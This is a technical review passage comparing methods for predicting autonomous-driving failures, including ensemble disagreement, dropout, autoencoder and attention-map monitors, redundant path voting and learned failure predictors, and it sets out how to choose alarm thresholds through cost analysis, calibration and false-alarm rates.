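The table gives precision, recall and F3 as percentages, in that order, averaged over the three warning times. The dropout column shows the best version, which uses 32 passes.

| Test drives | Dropout | Five networks | Fifty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
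| **Extreme conditions** | 22 / 96 / 71 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| **Milder weather** | 26 / 83 / 67 | 91 / 89 / 89 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
| **Faulty networks** | 63 / 95 / 90 | 100 / 92 / 93 | 98 / 93 / 93 |
| **Average** | 37 / 92 / 76 | 78 / 94 / 90 | 96 / 94 / 94 |

Average F3 was 90 for ensembles of five networks and 94 for ensembles of fifty, compared with 73 to 76 for the three best dropout versions. Two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, scored 75 and 66. Dropout missed only slightly more failures than the ensembles, but almost two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. Its precision was 36% to 37% whether the network ran 32, 64 or 128 times.

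F3 can be high even when many warnings are false. In extreme conditions, an ensemble of five networks caught every failure and scored 87, but its precision was 42%, so 58% of its warnings were false. An ensemble of ten did no better in these conditions, and among the ensembles that the researchers report in detail, only the one with fifty networks removed the false alarms. If precision were 100% and recall 42%, F3 would be only 45.

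Recall also fell as the warning time grew. Averaged over the three sets, the five-network ensemble had the same recall as fifty networks, 100% one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In the milder weather, recall at three seconds was only 70% for both. Moderate rain or fog may be harder to detect than a snowstorm at night because the images still look fairly normal, even though the network steers badly.

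Ensembles also needed little time and memory in this test. On a desktop processor, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty took 17.7, while dropout took 13.6 milliseconds for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128. Fifty networks needed 1.37 GB of memory. These figures are low because each copy of DAVE-2 is only 4.7 MB.

Precision would probably be lower on the road, where failures are far rarer than in these test drives. Grewal and colleagues also tested only one network design, in one simulator, at a single speed.

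### Do the results hold for newer planners?

Unlike DAVE-2, newer end-to-end planners combine several cameras into an overhead view of the scene, predict what other road users will do and output a path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on these planners using nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. The monitors had to predict whether a planned path would come within a metre of another road user, which happened in about 8% of cases.

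On a planner called UniAD, dropout had an AUROC of 64%, and its average precision of 12% was little better than guessing. An ensemble of five networks did much better, with an AUROC of 82% and an average precision of 43%. On another planner, VAD, the same kind of ensemble reached only 70% and 30%. A simple check of whether one network's planned path overlapped with its predictions of other road users did at least as well on VAD, at 72% and 38%. A separate network that Xiong and colleagues trained to recognise dangerous plans had an AUROC of about 90% on both planners.

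Ensembles again beat dropout on the one planner where the researchers tested both, but the near-perfect results from the Udacity simulator did not carry over. The test may have put both methods at a disadvantage. Dropout was active in only one part of the planner, and the ensemble's members differed only in the parts that the researchers had retrained, which left less room for disagreement. The test also measured collision risk, and a monitor that predicts collisions poorly may still predict lane departures well.

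Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied a task closer to lane keeping. They trained monitors to predict when VAD's path would be more than a metre to one side of the human driver's after three seconds. A monitor that used VAD's internal signals had an AUROC of 0.875. One that used only the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command reached 0.909, and adding the internal signals did not improve it. On sharp bends, where more than half of the paths were over a metre off, the best monitor reached only about 0.70. These monitors learned from labelled errors and did not use dropout or ensembles, but the result weakens the case that the best warning signs are inside the network.

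The computation that ensembles require is a bigger obstacle for large planners than it was for DAVE-2. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on another end-to-end planner, cites the computation needed to train several models as the drawback of ensembles. Running them is also slow. TransFuser++, a planner that uses cameras and laser scans, needs about 30 milliseconds per frame on a high-end graphics card, so five copies running one after another would process fewer than seven frames a second.

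Drawing many paths from a single network takes less computation. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) replaces TransFuser++'s planner with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path in a few steps. Different noise gives a different path, and the system can produce 128 of them at 29 frames a second. Despite the word "ensemble" in the title, all 128 paths come from the same network.

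Their car braked when the variance of the speeds in these paths passed a threshold. On one CARLA benchmark, this cut collisions with other vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1, although scores varied by four or five points between runs. On a benchmark with denser traffic, collisions fell slightly, but so did the driving score, because the car ran out of time more often. The researchers did not use the spread in steering, partly because the car already had a route to follow. The paths did fan out sideways beyond the last route point the car had received. Variance alone could not distinguish this ambiguity about the route from a gap in training.

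None of these studies tested whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts lane departures in a newer planner. Ensembles also may not always be the better choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) examined networks that predict how a bumper deforms. After a single training run, dropout's uncertainty bands contained the true result in all five test simulations, although an ensemble of ten networks made more accurate predictions.

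### When all the networks agree on a wrong answer

The main objection to using disagreement as a warning is that networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that in the clearer frame, where the five predictions ran from 0.8 to 1.2 degrees, the correct angle *y\** was −4 degrees because the networks had all followed the wrong line. For any set of predictions,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(y_n-y^*)^2=(\bar{y}-y^*)^2+s^2$$

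The average squared error is 25.02, of which the networks' shared error contributes 25 and their disagreement 0.02. A monitor that measures only disagreement would give this frame a very low score. Adding more networks makes the estimate of *s²* more accurate but does not reveal the shared error.

The Udacity results fit this explanation. Going from five networks to fifty raised average precision from 78% to 96% but left average recall at 94%, so the extra networks removed false alarms without catching more failures. The results don't prove the explanation, because some missed failures may have had scores just below the threshold or developed too late to show up three seconds ahead.

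Ryu and colleagues found more direct evidence of confident error in a planner. In their examples, the car's path led off the drivable area, but the planner's map gave the ground there a high drivability score. Wintel and colleagues also found dangerous situations that their 128 paths did not reveal, and suggested that the training data had covered such situations too narrowly.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, tested disagreement among five networks that predicted whether another road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. Mutual information, which measures only this disagreement, was worse at identifying wrong predictions than total entropy, which also includes the uncertainty the networks share. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal found the opposite for steering, so a score needs to be tested on the task it will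 be used for.

One reply to the objection is to use total uncertainty, but this helps only if the individual networks' predictions are uncertain. Another is to make the networks less alike. Grewal and colleagues used different random starting weights, but they also list other options, such as training each network on a different sample of the data or giving the networks different designs. Even then, if none of the recordings contains a gore with a worn line, no network will have been trained on one.

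Another reply is to correct the spread using errors measured on other data. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) combines a deep ensemble with conformal prediction, a technique for producing ranges that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. In a simple version, an engineer takes frames with known answers, divides each error by the ensemble's standard deviation for that frame, and finds the value that 95% of the ratios stay below. If that value is 3, the system reports a range of three standard deviations on either side of its prediction. About 95% of these ranges will contain the right answer over many similar frames, but the guarantee is an average and doesn't cover each frame individually. For the frame where all five networks are wrong, the range would be 1.0 ± 0.42 degrees, far from the correct value of −4.

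The remaining replies use evidence other than disagreement. Xiong and colleagues' network, trained on dangerous plans, can learn to recognise a mistake the planner makes confidently if the training data contain enough examples of it. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) is for driving models that describe their intended manoeuvre in words before planning a path. It checks whether the path matches the description, so it could catch a model that describes staying in lane and then plans a path into the gore. But if the model has mistaken the gore for a lane, the description and the path will match.

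## Predicting failure from disagreement, unfamiliar images and the planned path

Measuring disagreement between the networks in an ensemble will not expose a mistake they have all learned. A carmaker that buys its driving software as a finished product and cannot retrain it also cannot use an ensemble. Other monitors need no uncertainty estimate from the driving network. They detect warning signs in the camera image, a second system's output, records of past failures or the planned path.

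### Images unlike the training data

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If engineers train it only on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary road scenes well and unfamiliar scenes badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the size of the error as a warning score. For an image with *n* colour values *x_i*, rebuilt as *x′_i*, the score is

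$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The SelfOracle monitor warns when the average of this score over recent frames passes a threshold. Averaging keeps one odd frame from triggering a warning.

The tests used the Udacity simulator, with three steering networks, including DAVE-2, on three tracks. Darkness, rain, fog and snow built up and faded as the car drove. A failure was a crash or a departure from the road, and a warning counted only if it came more than four seconds beforehand. The best version caught 77% of failures. It also gave false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows in ordinary conditions, or about 55 an hour, and in 11.9% of uneventful windows in the altered conditions. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in ordinary conditions to two or three an hour but caught only 56% of failures. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed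 results do not support that combination.

The score seems to respond more to bad conditions than to an approaching failure. SelfOracle did almost as well when it had to warn six seconds ahead, which surprised Stocco and Calzana. They suggested that the simulated weather had made the images unusual long before the car failed. Such a score could help detect weather the car was not trained for, but it's less suited to predicting the bend where the car will leave its lane.

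Unfamiliarity may be a poor predictor of failure when conditions do not change from training. Advani and colleagues measured how unusual the internal signals of the planner VAD were compared with those from its training data. With signals from the front camera, this measure predicted plans that strayed far from the human driver's path or led to a collision no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500. SelfOracle's AUROC was 0.92. A likely reason for the gap, though the tests also differed in other ways, is that SelfOracle's test added weather absent from the training images, whereas VAD's test drives came from the same dataset as its training drives.

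The reconstruction error also gives every pixel the same weight, so an unusual sky can raise the score more than a worn lane line, even though the sky doesn't show where the lane is. Suppose the worn line fills 0.5% of the image, and the autoencoder gets each of its pixels wrong by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds 0.005 × 0.3² = 0.00045 to the score. A sky that fills 30% of the image, with an error of only 0.1 per pixel, adds 0.003, almost seven times as much.

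### Where the steering network's attention falls

An autoencoder that examines only the image cannot detect a fault in the driving network. If a badly trained network fails on a sunny road, the image looks normal and the score stays low. To catch such failures, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. If *f* is the steering network and *x* the image, the map is

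$$h(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The software adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, because a single map is too erratic. During normal driving, the influential pixels cluster around the edges of the road. In an example from a few seconds before a failure, many of them were in the background.

ThirdEye can score the map by its average intensity, its average change since the previous map, or the error an autoencoder trained on normal maps makes in reconstructing it. The first two scores ignore where the influential pixels are. In the paper's definition of the second, increases and decreases cancel, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the lane line to a hedge without changing in total strength. The reconstruction error can register such a shift.

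ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues reported that it improved on SelfOracle by 30% overall and predicted 85% more failures for deliberately faulty networks. In a later comparison by Grewal and colleagues, however, SelfOracle scored higher on average. ThirdEye's attention maps would also give little warning if the network concentrated on two clear lines that were actually the edges of a gore, because the maps would look much like those from ordinary lane keeping.

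### Comparing Autopilot with a second network

Another way to check a driving system is to run a different one beside it. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) did this with Tesla's first-generation Autopilot, using only its steering angle. The second system was a network similar to DAVE-2 that took in changes in the video over the past second. It was trained on samples from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas.

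To score disagreement, the software limits both steering angles to 10 degrees either way, divides them by 10, and adds up the differences over one second of video, or 30 frames. The best threshold was 10, equivalent to an average difference of 3.3 degrees over that second.

The researchers tested how well this score predicted disengagements, the moments when Autopilot switched off or the driver took over. Their dataset contained 6,500 disengagements. According to the paper's abstract, the method predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. In the body of the paper, however, 90.4% is the accuracy on a test split evenly between periods around disengagements and periods of undisturbed driving. The 9.6% error rate is the average of the share of disengagement periods that the method missed and the share of undisturbed periods that it flagged.

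On a real drive, ordinary windows are far more common. If the 6,500 disengagements all came from the 420 hours, the six-second periods around them make up about 2.6% of the driving. If both error rates are 9.6%, the precision is

$$\frac{0.904\times0.026}{0.904\times0.026+0.096\times0.974}\approx 0.20$$

So about four in five flagged seconds would be false alarms, and the monitor would flag almost six minutes of every undisturbed hour. These figures are estimates because Fridman and colleagues gave the two error rates separately only in a plot.

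The accuracy may also overstate how well the method works as an early warning. Each period around a disengagement ran from five seconds before it to one second after. In the last second, the human may already have been steering, and the score would then compare the second network with the driver. A disengagement also doesn't always mean that Autopilot was about to leave its lane, since a driver may just want to take an exit.

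A second system is useful only if it makes different mistakes. This one had learned from Autopilot's own steering, so it could have picked up some of Autopilot's errors. The same paper reports how often this problem occurred when two well-known image-recognition networks named the main object in 50,000 photographs. The networks disagreed on 23.3% of the photographs, which included 57.6% of the first network's errors. On the first network's other errors, 42.4% of the total, the second network gave the same wrong answer.

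Disagreement also does not show which system is right. At a fork, one may follow the left branch and the other the right, with both paths safely inside a lane. The car must then check its route to determine whether there is a problem.

### Voting among different kinds of path

Cvijetic, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes three NVIDIA networks that run together in the car and differ by design. LaneNet predicts lane lines, PathNet predicts the edges of drivable paths whether or not there are lines, and PilotNet predicts the path a human would drive. They differ in training data and structure as well as output, so worn paint should affect LaneNet more than PilotNet. An optional detailed map provides another path.

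NVIDIA's patent *Path perception diversity and redundancy in autonomous machine applications* explains how a car can combine several sources of path information, which can include the route taken by a vehicle ahead. The software first converts each source's output into lines on a common overhead view and labels them, for example as the centre of the current lane or the left branch of a fork. It then calculates the average sideways gap between each pair of lines with the same label and groups those that are close together. The largest group supplies the final path, and the confidence is the share of sources in that group, so it is 60% if three of five sources agree. If the confidence is below a threshold such as 50% or 40%, the car can return control to the driver.

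The average gap can hide a late divergence. Suppose two paths coincide for 40 m and then separate steadily to 3 m apart at 60 m. Their average gap is only 0.5 m, but a car following the wrong one would be well outside its lane by the end. The maximum gap would reveal this but would be more sensitive to noise in distant points. The patent allows for separate confidence values along the path, which could reduce the problem.

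The method also depends on the sources failing independently. If three networks are each independently wrong in 1% of frames, two or more will be wrong together in about 0.03% of frames. If glare blinds the camera they share in 0.1% of frames, it causes more than three times as many joint failures. A map and the path of the vehicle ahead are valuable because they do not depend on detecting lane markings.

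Even so, incorrect sources can outvote a correct one. If all three networks at Mountain View had followed the gore and only the vehicle ahead had indicated the proper lane, confidence in the path through the gore would have been 75%, and the car would not have issued a request. A monitor for lane departures might do better to treat a large disagreement with any reliable source as a warning, though this would raise more false alarms. Cvijetic does not report how many failures NVIDIA's system caught or how often it raised false alarms.

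### Learning from recorded failures

The monitors described so far rely on signs that should accompany failure. A monitor can also be trained on examples of failure to recognise what comes before them. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did this with about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads. They trained a driving network on one third of the data, ran it on another third to find its errors, trained a monitor to predict those errors, and kept the last third for testing. The monitor needed separate data because a network performs unusually well on the data it was trained on, which would have left too few errors to learn from.

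The monitor used four video frames and the car's recent speed and steering to predict failures by the driving network. A failure meant that the network's speed or steering would differ from the human's by more than a set threshold at any time in the next two seconds. The strictest threshold was 2 km/h or 5 degrees at the steering wheel, and the loosest was 5 km/h or 10 degrees.

The researchers measured the benefit by having the human drive a fixed share of the time, starting with the scenes the monitor ranked as most hazardous, and comparing this with handovers at regular intervals. For the loosest definition, they report a "safety gain" of 52.5% when the human drove 10% of the time and 349.9% when the human drove 40%. These figures make sense if a gain of 100% means that half as many failures remain, and the table uses that reading to estimate the reduction in failures. They cannot be gains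 in the number of failures avoided, because regular handovers at 40% should already avoid about 40% of failures, so avoiding all of them would be a gain of only about 150%.

| Share of driving by the human | Regular handovers | Monitor, strictest definition | Monitor, loosest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10% | 16% | 41% |
| **25%** | 25% | 37% | 70% |
| **40%** | 40% | 56% | 87% |

The monitor also did better than dropout uncertainty from the driving network. Hecker and colleagues suggest the monitor did worse under the strict definition because small differences in steering and speed are partly noise in how people drive.

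However, the car needs its driver for a quarter of the journey, so it is not much use at Level 3. The labels are also only loosely related to leaving the lane, because they include brief steering errors and errors in speed alone. Many failures happened at intersections, partly because the driving network had no information about the route.

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained a failure predictor on real disengagements, using up to ten seconds of sensor data. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) compared three kinds of evidence. Sequences of the car's motion, such as its speed, steering angle and acceleration, predicted disengagements with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for sequences of planned paths and 85.1% for camera images. Combining the predictions from all three raised accuracy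 to 89.1%.

Comparing successive planned paths can reveal a problem that a single path does not show. Two paths planned a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same stretch of road, so they should nearly coincide. If the planned position at the same point on the road keeps jumping from side to side, the planner does not have a stable estimate of where the lane is. But a planner that consistently follows the wrong line may produce steady paths, and this comparison would then miss the error.

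The combined monitor predicted more than 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate just under 15%. That is a much longer warning than the three seconds in most simulator tests. But if a car made one prediction every ten seconds, that rate would mean about 54 false alarms an hour.

Training on disengagements is useful because ordinary test drives keep producing new examples, but those examples also reflect the judgement of the person or system that ended the automated driving. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* includes both human interventions and automatic safety measures among the triggers for disengagement. If a cautious test driver intervenes when the car would have stayed in its lane, the monitor learns to predict the driver's caution rather than a lane departure. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic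 situations seven seconds in advance*, the method can recognise only kinds of situation that have occurred before.

### Internal signals compared with the planned path

Large planners produce thousands of internal numbers before they output a path, and it seems reasonable to expect the first signs of trouble in those numbers. According to Advani and colleagues, several monitors from 2025 use them. RiskMonitor, the collision monitor by Xiong and colleagues, uses the planner's internal signals for its own path and for other road users. REDOUBT combines a check for unusual internal signals with the uncertainty of the output. Argus instead monitors the planned path and intervenes when it detects a hazard.

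In an audit from September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested whether access to the internal signals improves the prediction. They trained one monitor on the internal signals, another on the system's outputs and a third on both, because a monitor that uses only the outputs might also predict failure well. If the monitor trained on both did no better than the one trained on outputs alone, the internal signals had added nothing useful.

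One of the two systems tested was LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. The researchers matched each predicted lane within 25 m to a real one and measured the average distance between the two. A frame counted as a failure if this error, averaged over its matched lanes, was more than half a metre. The internal signals predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor that used only features of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence scores, curvature and consistency of width, reached 0.825. Combining these features with the internal signals gave 0.811.

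This monitor flagged a third of all frames. The average lane error was 0.65 m in those frames and 0.43 m in the rest, so even the unflagged frames often had errors of 0.4 m or more, half of a 0.8 m lane margin. LanePerf, another 2025 monitor, also estimates how well a system detects lanes, but over several consecutive frames. It can reveal a gradual decline but is less suited to rejecting a single bad frame.

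The LaneSegNet test leaves out some of the most dangerous errors because it counts only predicted lanes that are fairly close to a real one. The measured error does not rise when the system misses a lane altogether or predicts a nonexistent lane in a gore.

For the other system, VAD, the monitor without internal access used 24 numbers. Twelve gave the planned path as six points over three seconds, nine described the car's motion, and three encoded the driving command, such as a left turn. The internal signals were 512 numbers. The table shows the AUROC for three definitions of failure.

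| Failure | Internal signals | Planned path, motion and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path more than 1 m to one side of the human's after three seconds** | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| **Final direction more than 10 degrees from the human's** | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| **Contact with the road boundary** | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal signals never produced a gain distinguishable from chance. The combined monitor's figures were slightly lower, but this does not mean that extra information is harmful, because a small network with 512 more inputs can more easily learn accidental patterns in its training data.

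The first two definitions may favour the monitor that uses the planned path, because they also use that path to define failure. Contact with the road boundary is a fairer test. To label those failures, the researchers placed the car's planned outline on a map and checked whether it touched the edge of the road where the human-driven car had not. The monitor had no access to the map. Even without the internal signals, the monitor that uses the planned path did better than the other monitor did with them.

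The result depends on which outputs the monitor combines. For a broader definition of failure that included collisions and large errors along the road, the car's motion and command had an AUROC of 0.753, and the planned path and command had 0.815. The internal signals did better than either, with 0.844. The outputs did better than the internal signals only when the monitor used the path, motion and command together, which gave 0.900. A study that compared the internal signals with the path alone would have concluded that the internal signals predict failure better.

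This is encouraging for carmakers, because such a monitor could run on bought-in software without access to the network. The finding may not apply everywhere, though. The researchers note that a car's motion is unusually informative in nuScenes, the dataset they used, where earlier work had planned competitive paths from motion alone. They also used small monitors, and a larger one might extract more from the internal signals. In Kuhn's results, camera images predicted disengagements better than either motion or planned paths did, so the car's surroundings matter for some failures, even if VAD's internal summary of them did not help here.

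### Why the result on bends matters

VAD's planned path was more than a metre to one side of the human driver's in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones. On the strongly curved paths, the best monitor's AUROC was only about 0.70.

The overall figure of 0.909 hides this because a monitor can get a high AUROC just by recognising bends. Suppose there are 900 frames on straight road, of which 18 are failures, and 100 on bends, of which 50 are failures. A monitor that gives every frame on a bend the same high score and every frame on straight road the same low score has an AUROC of 0.84, but it predicts failures no better than chance among the bend frames or among the straight ones.

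The results were similar for the direction of the path. The driving command alone, which indicates little more than whether the car is turning, predicted direction errors with an AUROC of 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

A lane-keeping monitor has to distinguish sharp bends the car can follow from those where it will run wide, which was difficult for these monitors. If it responds to curvature alone, it will either issue requests at every sharp bend, which drivers will soon ignore, or have a threshold so high that it misses the bend where the car runs wide. Engineers should therefore measure performance separately on straights and on bends of different sharpness. Many of the sharpest curves in nuScenes are probably turns at city junctions, so the figure for motorway bends could be higher or lower than 0.70.

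None of the audit's types of failure exactly matches a lane departure, either. Sideways error is measured from the human's path, so if the human changes lanes and VAD plans to stay put, a safe plan counts as a failure. Contact with the road boundary misses some lane departures, because the boundary is the outer edge of the mapped road and a path that drifts into the next lane never touches it. Contact occurred in 15.26% of frames. A usable car could not leave the road nearly that often, so these planning errors are very different from real departures.

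That difference arises mainly because the test was open-loop. VAD planned a path for each recorded frame, but no car drove it, and the next frame showed the view from wherever the human had driven. In a real car, the system would replan several times a second and might correct a one-metre error long before the car reached the line. It might also follow a slightly wrong path into a position it had rarely met in training, where its next path would be worse. The monitor's inputs would change too, because the car's speed and acceleration would no longer come from a competent human driver. Finding out how many of these warnings precede a lane departure would require a closed-loop test, in which the car follows its own planned paths.

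## Setting the threshold

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more lane departures but causes more false alarms, so whoever sets it is deciding how many needless interruptions one avoided departure is worth. There are four main ways to choose the threshold.

| Basis for the threshold | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | A calibrated probability of departure, and figures for cost and harm | The probability is wrong, or nobody can agree on the figures |
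| **False-alarm rate** | Scores from many hours of normal driving | It does not limit misses, and very rare alarms are hard to estimate |
| **Conformal calibration** (ranking past scores) | Independent scores from driving like that to come | Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and conditions change |
| **Labelled failures** | Many recorded departures | Departures are rare |

### Comparing the cost of a request with the harm of a departure

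Let *p* be the probability that the car will leave its lane if nobody intervenes, and *L* the harm if it does. A request costs *C*, which covers the interruption and any danger in the takeover itself, and it averts a share *q* of the harm. Without a request, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The request is worth making when

$$p>\frac{C}{qL}$$

If a departure is 1,000 times as bad as a request and a request averts 80% of the harm, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.125%. The centred car in the earlier example had a 2.2% risk, far above that. The threshold is less strict than it looks, because a car whose risk stayed at 0.125% in every three-second stretch would leave its lane about once every 40 minutes.

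Nobody can measure *L*/*C* precisely, and a tenfold error in it moves the threshold tenfold. The formula is still useful for working out what *L*/*C* is implied by a threshold that someone has picked by feel. With *q* at 0.8, a threshold of 1% implies that leaving the lane is only 125 times as bad as interrupting the driver.

The share *q* depends on the lead time and the driver. If the driver has so little time that a request averts only 20% of the harm, the threshold rises to 0.5%, so the car would need stronger evidence of danger to issue a late request than an early one. The higher threshold is correct because a late request achieves little, but it means the car also needs another response, such as braking.

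The rule also treats each decision as final, although the car can often wait for a better view. If *p* is 1% and the other figures are as before, requesting now has an expected loss of 3*C*, including the harm the request fails to avert. Suppose that one more second would settle whether the path is bad, so the car would issue a request only in the 1% of cases that need one. Waiting then has an expected loss of about 2.5*C* if the later request still averts 75% of the harm, which makes waiting the better choice, but about 4*C* if the request averts only 60%.

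### Checking and repairing the probabilities

The cost rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand of the stretches assigned 0.1% end in a departure. If the monitor reports 0.1% for stretches whose true risk is 1%, the car will issue no request even though the risk is eight times the intended threshold. AUROC does not reveal this fault, because dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Many scores are not probabilities. The confidence in NVIDIA's early patent, for example, is the share of path sources that agree, so a value of 60% does not mean a 40% chance of leaving the lane.

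To check calibration, an engineer sorts stretches of driving into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that ended in a departure. The expected calibration error combines the gaps into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|f_b-\bar p_b\big|$$

Bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* stretches, with average prediction *p̄_b* and observed frequency *f_b*. The calibration error can be misleading for rare events. In the earlier table, 20 of 10,000 stretches would have ended in a departure, so a monitor that always reported a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.2 percentage points and would never issue a request.

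The bins near the threshold matter most, and they need a lot of data. If each of 1,000 stretches has a true departure risk of 0.1%, the engineer should expect one departure but has a 37% chance of seeing none. Even with 10,000 stretches, the engineer should expect ten departures, with a standard deviation of about three.

If the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is good, a correction can be fitted on separate data. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

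$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Isotonic regression instead fits any step function that never decreases. It can follow a more irregular error but needs more departures to do so.

Engineers often train a monitor on equal numbers of departures and uneventful stretches, because departures are otherwise too rare to learn from. The monitor then overestimates the probability of a departure by an amount that can be calculated. If only 0.1% of stretches on the road end in a departure, the monitor's odds are about 1,000 times too high, and a score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. The threshold of 0.125% corresponds to a raw score of about 56%. This correction assumes that departures and uneventful stretches on the road look like those in the training data.

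The data for the correction should come from whole drives that the monitor has not been trained on. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so splitting the data by frame would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. For this reason, *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), which uses a small physical car on a track, splits its data by drive and keeps four of its 25 drives (16%) for calibration. Four drives can't represent every condition, and a correction fitted in good light may be wrong in the dark.

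### Including the driver in the decision

The cost rule uses one value of *q* for everybody, although a request to an alert driver is worth more than one to a sleeping driver. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) extends the rule with Bayesian decision analysis, which chooses the action with the best average outcome across all the uncertainties. The system forecasts the road and the driver's state a few steps ahead, for example ten half-second steps. It estimates the driver's state from signs such as blinking and updates the estimate as new signs arrive.

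The system first estimates the probability that conditions will soon fall outside its design domain, the range of conditions it was built for. If this probability exceeds a critical level, the system compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving, averaged over the forecasts. It asks the driver to take over if manual driving has an expected utility at least as high as automated driving. Otherwise, it makes an emergency stop, because the car is near its limits and the driver would probably do worse. The system can also learn how well a particular driver takes over. If it initially treats all rates of poor takeovers as equally likely, then after two poor takeovers out of eight, the estimated chance that the next will be poor is 30%.

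Ríos Insua and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated road made of cells, some containing rocks or puddles. An aware driver needed one time step to respond to a request, and a distracted driver needed three. In 1,000 simulated drives, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. They then made requests harder to trigger by raising the critical probability from 15% to 25% for rocks and from 25% to 30% for puddles. They also lowered the probability of distraction at which the car took back control from 75% to 50%. With both changes, crashes and skids fell substantially.

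The result supports including the driver's state, but it may overstate the case for fewer requests. The simulated car always detected a rock three cells ahead, whereas a car that has mistaken a gore for a lane has no such advantage over its driver. The researchers also set the critical levels by hand and left optimising them to future work. Those levels matter a great deal because the system compares utilities only after the probability has passed one of them.

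### Fixing the rate of false alarms

An engineer who has no probabilities and no recorded failures can still limit how often the monitor interrupts normal driving. Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella did this for SelfOracle, their monitor based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They collected scores from normal driving and fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities:

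$$f(x)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

The choice of curve has a rationale. If each pixel's error roughly follows a normal distribution, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution. The fitting procedure finds the *α* and *β* that make the observed scores most likely. If *F* is the share of the fitted curve below a given score, and *ε* the acceptable share of false alarms, the threshold is

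$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

In one of their examples, *α* was 15 and *β* was 392. The table gives the thresholds from that curve and converts each quantile into alarms, assuming one independent score per second.

| Quantile (1 − *ε*) | Threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 0.065 | 36 an hour |
| **0.999** | 0.076 | 3.6 an hour |
| **0.9999** | 0.086 | One in about 2.8 hours |
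| **0.99999** | 0.096 | One in about 28 hours |

With one independent score a second, even a threshold at the 0.99 quantile gives an alarm every 100 seconds on average. With ten independent scores a second, every rate in the table would be ten times higher. Real scores are not independent, so alarms come in runs. At the 0.999 quantile, the score is above the threshold for an average of 3.6 seconds an hour. If each run lasts five seconds and triggers one alert, the driver gets an alert about once every 83 minutes.

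The lower rows of the table depend on the shape of the curve far beyond most of the data. If the true scores followed a log-normal distribution, another common skewed curve, with the same mean and standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at the threshold of 0.065 would be 1.4% instead of 1%. That difference would be easy to miss in a short recording. At 0.096, there would be about nine times as many false alarms as planned, or one every three hours instead of one every 28 hours. An hour of driving contains only 3,600 one-second windows, so it provides almost no direct evidence about an event that should occur once in 100,000 windows.

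In SelfOracle's results, the fit got worse further into the tail. With *ε* at 5%, the false-alarm rate in normal conditions was close to the target. With *ε* at 1%, it was about 0.2% in normal conditions, a fifth of the target, and about 5% in the altered weather. One possible reason for the low rate in normal conditions is that the monitor averages the score over several frames, which removes some of the extremes. With *ε* below 1%, recall fell close to zero, so this score could not provide both rare false alarms and useful warnings.

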